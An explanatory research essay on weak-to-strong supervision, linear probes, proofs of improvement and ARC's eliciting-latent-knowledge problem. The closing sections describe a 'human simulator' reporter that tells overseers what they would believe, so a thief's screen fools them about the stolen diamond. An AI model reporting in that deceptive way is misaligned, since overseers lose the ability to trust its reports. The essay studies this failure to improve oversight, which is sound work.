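# Whether concepts beyond a supervisor's understanding are linearly available in strong models

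## The question, and what "beyond a supervisor's understanding" can mean

Machine-learning models learn many tasks by being trained to match the answers, or labels, that a supervisor gives for a set of examples. Usually the supervisor knows the task better than the model does. In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model is trained on labels from a less capable person or smaller model, and some of those labels are wrong. Several proofs show that the strong model can still become more accurate than its supervisor. They assume that the target concept, the rule that gives the correct answer for every input, is a weighted sum of numbers the strong model already produces internally. Nobody has settled whether this assumption holds when the supervisor cannot judge the concept or does not have it at all.

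A reviewer might have to label computer programs "safe" or "unsafe" for a model that already catches flaws the reviewer misses. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) lists code security among the judgments to elicit from a superhuman model, and describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of code too complicated for people to assess. Part of this has already happened. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

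A scientist might have to label claims "true" or "false" for a model that predicts experimental results better than the scientist can. Such models exist in some fields but remain hypothetical in others. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports one such case. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a specially trained system that picked the better of two research ideas in language processing 64.4% of the time, well ahead of human experts, though off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing on the full test. On experiments in the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) reports accuracy of 14–26% for models and about 20% for experts. The experts could also tell which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they judged outcomes more predictable, while the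 models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever their stated confidence.

### Representations, directions and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At each layer it holds the input as a list of numbers, called activations, and that list is the layer's representation of the input. Real lists run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a model represents program A as (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and program B as (1.0, 1.5, 0.5). A direction is a fixed set of weights, one per activation, say (0.5, 1.0, −2.0). Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up gives each program a score:

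A: 0.5 × 2.0 + 1.0 × (−1.0) + (−2.0) × 0.5 = −1.0

B: 0.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 1.5 + (−2.0) × 0.5 = 1.0

If safe programs reliably score above zero and unsafe ones below, this direction corresponds to the concept "safe". The three weights are called a direction because they define an arrow in space, and the score measures how far along that arrow a program lies.

A linear probe learns such weights from labelled examples. It has the form ŷ = g(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant that shifts the threshold, and g a function that turns the score into a label or a probability. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool to study what individual layers do. The model stays frozen, so training a probe on the toy example can change the weights (0.5, 1.0, −2.0) but not the activations. Fine-tuning trains the model further,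 which changes the activations too. A concept that lies along no direction beforehand may therefore lie along one afterwards, and Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's labels made the correct answers easier to recover with a linear probe.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used today's models to study the problem, with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a language model of roughly GPT-2's ability on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a GPT-4-level model, the student, on those labels, errors included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to serve as a ceiling. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over its supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and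 the ceiling 90%, it is 0.5. On 22 language tasks, the student beat its supervisor and typically recovered about half of the gap. On reward modelling, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, it usually recovered only about a tenth.

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the large model had learned before the experiment, so the supervisor only needs to elicit a skill the model already has. They acknowledge that the analogy is weak in one respect, because people had answers to these tasks and the large model had probably seen text containing such answers in its original training. A superhuman skill might not appear in text this way and might be harder to elicit. Their plan for aligning future systems therefore explicitly assumes that the concepts people care about will be "natural" to those systems. How much the experiment supports that assumption depends on how a concept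 exceeds its supervisor's understanding.

### Three ways to be beyond a supervisor

Often a supervisor understands a concept but fails to judge correctly whether it applies in a particular case. OpenBSD's reviewers knew what it means for an attacker to crash a machine remotely, but they missed one place in the code where this was possible. When Anthropic reported the flaw, the maintainers fixed it, which they could hardly have done without understanding it. A reviewer has the same problem with the million lines of code in Burns and colleagues' example, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) raises to a billion. The reviewer understands the question "Does this program contain a backdoor?" as well as they would for ten lines, but can't reliably answer it. Similarly, a scientist who can't say whether a drug lowers blood pressure still knows what the claim means and which trial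 would settle it. In science, an experiment can supply the label later, which is often not possible in code review. The system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, for example, learned from 6,000 pairs of ideas whose results were already in published papers.

In other cases the supervisor lacks the concept but could learn it. For example, a program can leak a password through the time it takes to reject a wrong guess. Reviewers who don't know this will mark such programs safe no matter how long they inspect them, but a few hours of instruction would change their labels. People can also learn concepts from a machine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues report that four chess grandmasters solved more puzzles of a given kind after studying the solutions of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. What a supervisor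 can learn also depends on the teaching. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of tasks that a learner can manage only with guidance, and proposes that a language model could act as the guide.

Finally, there may be concepts that no supervisor could grasp, however much teaching they had. Philosophers call this cognitive closure, and Colin McGinn has argued that the mind–body problem may be closed to humans in this way. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm an example. Anyone who explained the concept would show that people can grasp it, and repeated failures to teach it could equally be the result of poor teaching. Observers could establish at most that a model's score predicts outcomes that matter and that no one has yet explained what the score measures.

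In most of the standard examples in this literature, including the usual versions of the reviewer and the scientist, the supervisor understands the concept but cannot tell whether it applies in a particular case. This makes the problem easier in one respect, because words such as "vulnerability" and "true" are common in training text, so a model has had ample opportunity to learn the ordinary concepts. Experiments on ordinary concepts are therefore relevant evidence for these examples, but they are much weaker evidence about concepts that no human text contains.

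The division is less clean than these examples suggest. In one chess position from Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero moves a bishop past the square where it will end up and then draws it back, instead of moving it there directly. The detour encourages Black to advance a pawn, which several moves later lets White soundly sacrifice the queen for two lesser pieces and continue developing. Grandmasters know about both provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens. When shown the line, the grandmaster in the study saw the point of the provocation and called the bishop move "clever". By that measure, the grandmaster already had the concept and had only missed an instance of it. Yet the same player had found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles on the theme, then found it in two of four new ones after studying the solutions, which suggests there was something to learn.

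A workable test of whether a supervisor has a concept is what it would take to correct their labels. A supervisor who only needs more time on each example has the concept, while one who needs instruction that then carries over to new examples lacked it. By this test the queen sacrifice is a learnable concept, though eight puzzles are weak evidence, and Schut and colleagues use "super-human knowledge" for both new reasoning over existing knowledge and knowledge that people lack. The distinction matters in practice because a reviewer who has never heard of timing leaks will mislabel every program that has one in the same way, and a strong model can learn a consistent error as easily as the truth.

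### Computed, linearly available, findable, nameable

Several claims about what a model contains are easy to confuse. A model computes a concept if the correct answer can be read from its activations at some layer by a method much simpler than working it out from the input. The method must be simpler because the text of a program, for example, already determines whether the program is safe, so a sufficiently complex method could work out the answer itself. A concept is linearly available if some direction in activation space gives the correct answer, in practice to a stated accuracy. The direction is findable if the supervisor can identify it with the labels or tests they actually have. It is nameable if someone can explain to people what it means.

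Probes provide evidence for the first two properties, but they have known weaknesses. A probe may succeed by memorizing which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task that assigns random labels to words to measure how much the probe can achieve by memory alone. A low score can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Even when a probe scores well, the model may not rely on the information, and testing whether it does requires intervening on the activations.

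OthelloGPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, computes the color of each disc without making it linearly available. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compares probes that read whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes reach about 75% accuracy, while probes with one extra layer reach over 98%. Linear probes do worse because the network records whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. Linear probes that read "mine" or "yours" exceed 99%.

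No weighted sum of those two facts can express this. If m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t is 1 for Black's turn and −1 for White's, then the score am + bt + c must be positive when m and t agree and negative when they differ. Adding the two cases where they agree gives 2c > 0, but adding the two where they differ gives 2c < 0.

Burns and colleagues built an artificial case of a concept that is linearly available but not findable. They represented science questions as lists of a model's activations and trained a supervisor probe on only the first part of each list. They then trained a student probe on the whole lists, using the supervisor's labels. Correct labels would have led the student to a better direction, but it ended up scarcely more accurate than the supervisor because it could also use the supervisor's direction, which fitted the labels perfectly. When they replaced the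 supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student was far more accurate than its labels. Whether a direction is findable therefore depends on the labels as well as the model.

Researchers can also find a concept in a model without being able to name it. Schut and colleagues extracted directions from AlphaZero without human labels and kept those that helped a second network choose better moves. One grandmaster studied puzzles illustrating such a direction and then got a new one wrong. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably had not learned the concept. They add that more examples might have been enough, so the result does not show that the concept was impossible to convey. Giving the direction a name would not have helped. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues for coining new words for machine concepts, but acknowledges that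 being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

The four properties do not form a strict hierarchy. For example, "black disc" is easy to name but lacks a direction in OthelloGPT.

### Availability at a layer, a position and a range of inputs

Saying that a concept is linearly available "in a model" leaves out the layer and the position in the text. The 2016 paper on linear probes found that classes become steadily easier to separate with a probe in deeper layers. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a direction for factual answers became reliable only about a third of the way through the model. Position matters because a language model has a separate representation at each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Lampinen and colleagues read theirs at the token "Yes"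 or "No" after a question, so that they could compare the model's representations of the true and the false answer. The same weights might give nothing useful one token earlier.

The range of inputs matters most when the supervisor is the weaker party. In OthelloGPT, "black disc" is linearly available on Black's turns alone, where it coincides with "mine", and on White's turns alone, where it coincides with "yours", but not across both together. In language models, the range can shift within a single conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers when the model saw a question alone. After a user announced an "opposite day" and a few exchanges had followed the rule, false answers scored as factual and true ones as non-factual. Adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data produced a more robust direction. In a conversation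 about machine consciousness, this direction's scores for basic science questions held roughly steady, but its scores for questions on that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, reversed.

A direction that works on one range of inputs may fail on a wider range, though a different direction might still work there, as the repair for opposite day illustrates. For example, a reviewer can confirm that a direction separates safe from unsafe programs of a few hundred lines, at a given layer and at the last token. But the reviewer needs the model for programs that are too long to check, and the same direction may fail on those.

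## Where proofs of weak-to-strong improvement assume linear availability

The best-known proof of weak-to-strong improvement, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024), assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution and that the strong model's representation already holds the target concept across that distribution. Under these assumptions, a student trained on a supervisor's faulty labels has a lower average error than the supervisor by at least the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the labels. Burns and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their experiments, where students that disagreed more with their supervisors gained more.

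### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem concerns tasks whose answer is a number, such as the solubility of a molecule or a score for how safe a program is. It uses these symbols:

- P is the distribution that inputs x come from.
- h_w(x) and h_s(x) are the supervisor's and the strong model's representations of x.
- f_w turns the supervisor's representation into a label, so the label for x is f_w(h_w(x)).
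- h* is an ideal representation and f* reads the correct answer from it, so the target concept is f*(h*(x)). The proof only ever uses the two together.
- F_s is the set of functions that the student may apply to h_s(x). Training searches this set and leaves h_s unchanged.
- f_sw is the member of F_s whose outputs come closest to the supervisor's labels.
- d(a, b) is the average of (a(x) − b(x))² over inputs from P.

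There are two conditions. F_s must be convex, which means that if it contains two functions it also contains every weighted average of them. The target must also be realizable: some function f_s in F_s must satisfy f_s(h_s(x)) = f*(h*(x)). Writing f∘h for "apply h, then f", the theorem states that

d(f_sw∘h_s, f*∘h*) ≤ d(f_w∘h_w, f*∘h*) − d(f_sw∘h_s, f_w∘h_w).

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. This bound holds for any labels, whether the supervisor is good, bad, or unaware of the concept.

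Researchers often fine-tune a large model by retraining only its last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the activations below it. F_s is then the set of all linear functions of those activations. This set is convex, so the convexity condition is always met. Realizability means that some weights w and constant b make w·h_s(x) + b equal to the correct answer on inputs from P, so it assumes that the answer is linearly available at the layer just below the output for those inputs.

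For yes-or-no concepts, the theorem requires more than a successful linear probe. Suppose a representation holds three numbers, each +1 or −1, and the concept is the majority sign. The sum x1 + x2 + x3 is positive exactly when the majority is positive, so a linear probe classifies every input correctly. But the weighted sum that best predicts the value of the majority sign (+1 or −1), ½(x1 + x2 + x3), is off by ½ on every input, so the concept is not realizable in the theorem's sense.

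*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, where the student has to match the probability of each answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju list realizability and convexity as explicit conditions. Single logistic layers do not form a convex set, so they train a weighted average of many such layers.

### The step that needs the concept

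Let S be the student's outputs, L the labels and T the target. Let V be the set of all functions the student could have learned, which are the members of F_s applied to h_s. V is convex because F_s is. Training selects S as the member of V closest to L, called the projection of L onto V.

For any function g, write g − L as (g − S) + (S − L). Squaring and averaging gives

d(g, L) = d(g, S) + d(S, L) + 2·E[(g − S)(S − L)],

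where E[…] is the average over inputs from P. If g belongs to V, it cannot be closer to the labels than S is, so d(g, L) ≥ d(S, L) and therefore

d(g, S) + 2·E[(g − S)(S − L)] ≥ 0.

Now let g be a small step from the student towards the target: g = S + t(T − S), with t between 0 and 1. This is a weighted average of S and T. S belongs to V, and **realizability puts T in V as well**, so by convexity g belongs to V and the inequality applies to it. This is the only place where the proof uses realizability. Substituting g gives

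t²·d(T, S) + 2t·E[(T − S)(S − L)] ≥ 0.

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves E[(T − S)(S − L)] ≥ 0. The expansion above holds for every function g, and when g = T this inequality makes its last term at least zero. Hence d(T, L) ≥ d(T, S) + d(S, L), which is the theorem.

A small move from S towards the truth cannot bring the student closer to the labels, because S is already the closest function to them in V. When the target lies outside V, the student cannot make that move, and fitting the labels as well as possible may take it further from the truth. A linear student can also move away from the truth, which forces the average to be exactly zero, so the improvement equals the misfit.

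### Three small cases

Let x1 and x2 be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. The functions 1, x1, x2 and x1x2 are then uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, so the mean square of any weighted sum of them is the sum of the squared weights. The best linear student keeps the terms of the labels that it can express and drops the others.

| Case | Target | Labels | Student can use | Student learns | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
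|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | 0.8·x1 + 0.3·x1x2 | 1, x1, x2 | 0.8·x1 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| B | x1x2 | 0.6·x1x2 | 1, x1, x2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1 |
| C | x1 | 0.8·x1 + 0.3·x1x2 | 1, x1, x2, x1x2 | 0.8·x1 + 0.3·x1x2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

In case A, x1 could record whether a program is safe (+1) or unsafe (−1), and x2 whether it is short (+1) or long (−1). The reviewer labels short programs ±1.1, which is nearly right, and long ones ±0.5, which is less confident. The error in these labels is −0.2·x1 + 0.3·x1x2, with mean square 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The student cannot vary its confidence with length, so it outputs ±0.8 for every program, and its mean squared error falls to 0.04, exactly as the theorem requires.

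Squared error falls only on average. It rises from 0.01 to 0.04 on short programs and falls from 0.25 to 0.04 on long ones. The reviewer's labels already had the right sign everywhere, so the student's scores are better calibrated but its verdicts are no better.

In case B the target is the product x1x2. For example, a program might be safe only if it reads and writes data in the same format, with x1 recording the format it writes and x2 the format it reads. The reviewer's labels have the right sign for every program but are only 0.6 times the size of the target. No weighted sum of 1, x1 and x2 is correlated with the product, so the student's best fit to the labels is zero for every program. The student's error is therefore 1, against 0.16 for the reviewer. The theorem's inequality would require 1 ≤ 0.16 − 0.36, which is false.

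Like "black disc" in OthelloGPT, the product has no direction in this representation, although x1 and x2 determine it.

Case C has the same target and labels as case A, but the representation now includes x1x2, so the student reproduces the labels perfectly. The theorem still holds, but the improvement it guarantees equals the misfit, which is zero.

### When a linear student beats its supervisor

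The three cases follow from one formula. Any function splits into a part that the student can express as a weighted sum of its activations and a remainder that is uncorrelated with everything the student can express. Write the target as T_in + T_out and the supervisor's error as E_in + E_out. The labels are the target plus the error. With unlimited data, a linear student keeps the expressible part of the labels, T_in + E_in. Writing |·|² for the mean square:

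Student's error = |E_in|² + |T_out|²

Supervisor's error = |E_in|² + |E_out|²

Improvement = |E_out|² − |T_out|²

The student beats its supervisor exactly when the part of the target outside the student's span is smaller than the part of the supervisor's error outside that span. The improvement is 0.09 − 0 in case A, 0.16 − 1 in case B and 0 − 0 in case C. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) derives this identity in a more general form that covers combinations of supervisors, and recovers Charikar and colleagues' result for a linear student by setting T_out to zero.

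E_in appears in both errors, so the student inherits in full every mistake that it can express. Suppose the target is x1, as in case A, but the labels are x2 + 0.3·x1x2. The student learns x2. Its error is 2 and the supervisor's is 2.09, so the improvement is again 0.09, as the theorem guarantees. But the student has learned only whether programs are short. It has learned nothing about whether they are safe, because although a direction for "safe" exists, these labels cannot be used to find it.

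The formula also shows why the misfit predicts improvement less reliably than the theorem suggests. Measuring the misfit requires no correct answers, because it compares the student's outputs with the labels. It equals |T_out + E_out|², which matches the improvement only if T_out is zero or cancels out. In case B the misfit is 0.36, which would suggest improvement, but the student gets much worse.

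Li and Cai show that no amount of unlabelled data can establish whether a student will improve on the labels it is trained on. In their example, u, z and v are independent and each +1 or −1, the student can express u and z but not v, and the labels are 2u + z + v. If the target is ½u + v, the student's mean squared error is 1 higher than that of the labels. If the target is −½u − v, it is 3 lower. The inputs, the labels, the trained student and the misfit are identical in both cases. Correct answers on some inputs would distinguish the two cases, but a supervisor who does not understand the task does not have those answers.

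Charikar and colleagues also prove a version that allows realizability to fail slightly. If the best function available to the student misses the target by a mean squared error of ε, the guaranteed improvement shrinks by a term of order √ε, plus further terms that vanish as the number of labels grows. For a linear student with unlimited data, the square root of the misfit is at most |T_out| + |E_out|, and |T_out| is √ε. Once the misfit exceeds 4ε, |E_out|, the supervisor's error that the student cannot express, must therefore be larger than |T_out|, and the student is certain to gain. The question is then how small ε is rather than whether the concept is exactly available, and measuring ε again requires correct answers.

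In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the misfit sometimes matched the student's gain in accuracy and sometimes its loss. They generated artificial tasks that were linear functions of a fixed random network's output, pre-trained a two-layer supervisor and an eight-layer student on ten of them, and then ran weak-to-strong training on a hundred new ones. The improvement closely matched the misfit, as it did when they predicted physical properties of molecules. When they swapped the two networks, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead. The same reversal occurred without a swap when they pre-trained on only five tasks with 250 examples each, because the larger network then learned the worse representation. A larger model therefore does not guarantee a small ε. In the successful artificial runs, pre-training had used correct answers to tasks from the same family as the targets,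 which favors realizability.

### Rich enough for the concept, too poor for the errors

The formula requires a representation that captures the concept, which keeps |T_out|² small, but not the supervisor's errors, which keeps |E_out|² large. Adding activations can shrink both terms but never increase them. A strong model that has read a lot of human writing may well represent the mistakes people make. A linear student can then learn to predict what its supervisor would believe, a failure known as the human simulator.

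Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student whose only input is which words occur can copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. A linear probe on the representations of SentenceBERT, a language model that turns sentences into lists of activations, did better than the rule, even on reviews that contain neither word. In principle, a richer student would also copy the rule. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a condition under which a student with weak enough regularization (a penalty on large weights) fits almost any labels of bounded size with nearly zero training error.

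Several proofs avoid part of this tension by assuming students that can express the supervisor's errors but, because of how they are trained, don't learn all of them.

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) assumes that the target concept is the sign of a single coordinate, that this coordinate is among the most prominent in the student's representation, and that it also appears among the supervisor's features. The student fits every label, including the errors. Yet as the number of labels grows, its accuracy on new inputs can go from chance to nearly perfect, even when the supervisor's own accuracy is close to chance. With enough labels, their weak correlation with the truth is sufficient because the student's representation amplifies the direction that encodes the concept.

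Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the target is linear in the features and show that a student can outperform its supervisor even when both share the same features and training rule. This can happen when the student has enough labels to learn the signal but too few to copy the supervisor's noise. The paper cites a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually erased the gain.

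In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) use early stopping to train a student that is a very wide network with random, fixed inner weights. The student would reproduce its supervisor exactly if training ran forever. If training stops at the right time, the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the supervisor's, or about 0.01 when the supervisor's error is 0.1 and the target has mean square 1. This requires a supervisor large enough to learn every component of the target. They conclude that the student "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent," because a component the supervisor cannot learn is missing from the labels, whenever training stops.

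All three mechanisms address the errors. Like Charikar and colleagues' theorem, they require a representation that can express the target, but they also make assumptions about the supervisor that the theorem does not.

### Proofs that replace the assumption

Lang and colleagues replace the assumption of a linear direction with assumptions about neighboring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same text. They assume that the student usually gives neighbors the same answer. Their main condition, called expansion, is that any sizeable share of the wrongly labelled inputs has neighbors among the correctly labelled ones, and that these neighbors' share of the correctly labelled inputs is at least a fixed multiple of the first share. A student that repeats the supervisor's mistakes will then also get many correctly labelled neighbors wrong, which raises its training error, so it does better to correct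 the mistakes.

The expansion condition fits a supervisor who makes scattered errors much better than it fits the reviewer who has never heard of timing leaks, because a program with a timing leak may have few neighbors that carry the right label. The proof also assumes that the supervisor is right on more than half of the labelled inputs in each class. Lang and colleagues show that the expansion condition can be tested on data, but the test needs some correct answers because the condition depends on which labels are wrong.

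*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves weak-to-strong improvement for a student that learns its features during weak-to-strong training instead of starting with them. Inputs contain an easy pattern, a hard pattern or both, much as a photograph of a dog may show its face, its tail or both. The hard pattern can appear with either sign, so the linear supervisor performs at chance on inputs that contain only that pattern. The student, a small nonlinear network that can represent the correct rule, learns the hard pattern from inputs that contain both, which the supervisor can label correctly using the easy one.

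Of these results, this one is the closest to a student learning something its supervisor lacks. The supervisor recognizes the concept in easy inputs but misses it in others, like a reviewer who knows what a backdoor is but misses well-hidden ones. The proof requires enough inputs that contain both the easy pattern and the hard one for the student to connect them. If the supervisor cannot recognize a concept in any input, the student has no easy pattern to start from.

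Two proofs from 2026 assume that pre-training has brought the student close to the right direction, but not exactly to it. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), the student starts with a small set of directions that can be combined to give the target direction, and weak-to-strong training finds the right combination. The number of examples it needs depends on the size of this set, not on the much larger number of input dimensions. But the proof also requires the supervisor's own neurons to point almost exactly along the target direction, and it does not guarantee that the student gets closer to that direction than the supervisor's errors allow. The result explains how a supervisor that has a concept can elicit it efficiently from a larger model, but it does not address concepts the supervisor lacks.

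Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model pre-training itself. They assume that pre-training finds the direction along which its data vary most, and that this direction is sufficiently aligned with the target. They also assume that the supervisor's direction is positively correlated with the target. Without pre-training, their student learns nothing useful even from correct labels. The proof guarantees success only when the student starts close to the true direction, with a limit between about 0.6 and 6.1 degrees depending on the shape of the target function. In simulations, starting up to about 50 degrees away was sometimes enough.

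So even here, the concept's availability is an assumption, now about the pre-training data. None of these proofs derives linear availability, or the condition used in its place, for a concept the supervisor lacks. Most of them start after pre-training, when the representation either contains the concept or does not, and a theorem about learning from labels cannot determine which.

Yao and colleagues add some evidence from real models. They repeated weak-to-strong training on hundreds of versions of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, saved during pre-training. Students outperformed their supervisors only after enough pre-training, and the gains correlated with the extent to which the models encoded high-level concepts as directions. We would expect this if linear availability drives the gains, but both could also rise because the models were improving in general. Measuring the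 gains also required correct answers to compare against, so the correlation comes from concepts that people can already judge.

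## Ontology identification and what a linear translator would solve

The proofs of weak-to-strong improvement assume that the strong model's activations already hold the target concept in a convenient form. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that has the relevant information in an inconvenient form. They ask how to train it to answer ordinary questions truthfully when nobody can check the answers.

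### The guarded diamond

In their example, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the building's many actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, a trained model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera will record next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

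Some actions would let a thief take the diamond from behind a screen that shows it still in place. People who saw only the predicted video would approve these actions. But the predictor must account for the screen to forecast that video correctly, so its internal computation contains information that would change their minds. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information with a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Here the predictor is the strong model, the people who label the reporter's training examples are the supervisor, and a linear probe would be a very simple reporter.

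The obvious way to train a reporter is to use only situations that people fully understand and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. To show how this could fail, the report supposes that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which depend directly on which others. The predictor sets the nodes for the actions and the first part of the video to their known values, works out probabilities for the rest, and reads off the second part of the video. The people's net has different nodes, and they fill it in after watching the whole video.

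Two different reporters would pass the training. The direct translator computes the people's nodes from the predictor's. If the predictor has a node recording what is at each point in space, the translator can find the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them. When the thief's screen is good enough to fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

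On situations that people fully understand, both reporters give the same answers, so the labels can't separate them. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes.

Better labels solve only part of the problem. Someone who operates the vault can tamper with the camera and label the result correctly, which catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But training might instead produce a reporter that imitates a very careful observer, one who checks for every trick people could have thought of. That reporter would still miss an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no person knows about. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that teaching can always keep up with training. They expect that a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which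 predicts protein shapes, could cost much less to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does.

In the transistor example, people don't understand the physics, but they know what it means to tamper with a camera. The report considers only questions like this one, about concrete facts that people can easily understand. That includes the case of a reviewer who can't check a million lines of code for a backdoor, but not the case where the supervisor lacks the target concept altogether, because the direct translator would have no node in the human's model to fill in.

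### When two models of the world don't line up

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the case where the trained model does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. Eliciting latent knowledge is the wider problem, which also includes predictors that do something more complicated, such as running their own learning process or pursuing goals internally. In 2021 they could not tell whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

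In the standard example of a mismatch, which comes from physics, people think about solid objects and liquids while the model might represent only atoms. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" finds this picture useful for building examples but doesn't consider it very likely. A model might also work at a higher level than people do, forecasting events from unfamiliar principles of sociology without representing what any individual believes or wants. A translator would then have to reconstruct those facts about individuals from the model's higher-level representation.

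The authors worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the model's internal computations are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts, and people might not recognize them as abstractions at all. They point to the large language models of the time, in which researchers could recognize some structures but could not recognize many others. They grant that such models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet, but they also think it possible that some of the computation has no short explanation, and that models will become harder to understand as they approach and pass human ability.

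### The complexity penalty and its counterexample

Internal structure might separate the two reporters if labels can't. One strategy in the report adds a penalty for complexity, so that training favors the simpler of two reporters that fit the labels equally well. The human simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world and a method for drawing conclusions from it, while the direct translator only needs a way to find each human concept in the predictor. To answer a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, it would need to find only a few concepts.

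The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human simulator's size depends on the human model, not the predictor, while the direct translator may have to grow with the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator has to pick out the bodies that are people. If it represents molecules, the translator must first assemble them into bodies. If it represents atoms or fields, the translator needs more steps. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the human simulator takes 10 million bits to describe and each step adds 3 million bits to the translator. The penalty then favors the translator for up to three steps and the simulator for four or more.

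Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic and that it can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they argue that other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited solutions from the public, required every proposal to handle the counterexample. Each had to work even if the translation was arbitrarily complex and a single human node depended on a fixed fraction of an arbitrarily large predictor.

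A penalty on computing time works somewhat better, because the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to draw a person's conclusions from scratch. The advantage disappears if those conclusions are easy to draw, or if the translator has to look up a large share of a net with 10 trillion nodes. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not rule out that a clever set of training questions could preserve the advantage, and leaves the idea for further research. A linear probe relies almost entirely on this reuse, since it computes only one weighted sum.

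### A map between two models of the world

Christiano has also stated the problem more formally. A person's model of the world consists of a set S of possible histories, a probability distribution P over them, a set Ω of possible observations, such as videos, and a function O that gives the observation each history would produce. The AI system has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and function O′, but the same observations Ω. The intended translation is a correspondence map c from S′ to S, which might group particles into objects or sort plants into the categories people use.

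Suppose that someone asks a question q after an observation ω, and let Answer(q, ·) be the reply that a person would give if they held a certain distribution over histories in S. The two reporters then become:

Direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The direct translator updates the AI system's model on the observation and then translates the result. The human simulator updates the person's model on the same observation and never uses c. In effect, it replaces c with a map that takes a history in S′, generates the video that would result, and picks the human history that best explains it. If the video looks the same whether the diamond is safe or a screen hides its theft, this map sends both histories to "safe", while the intended map distinguishes them.

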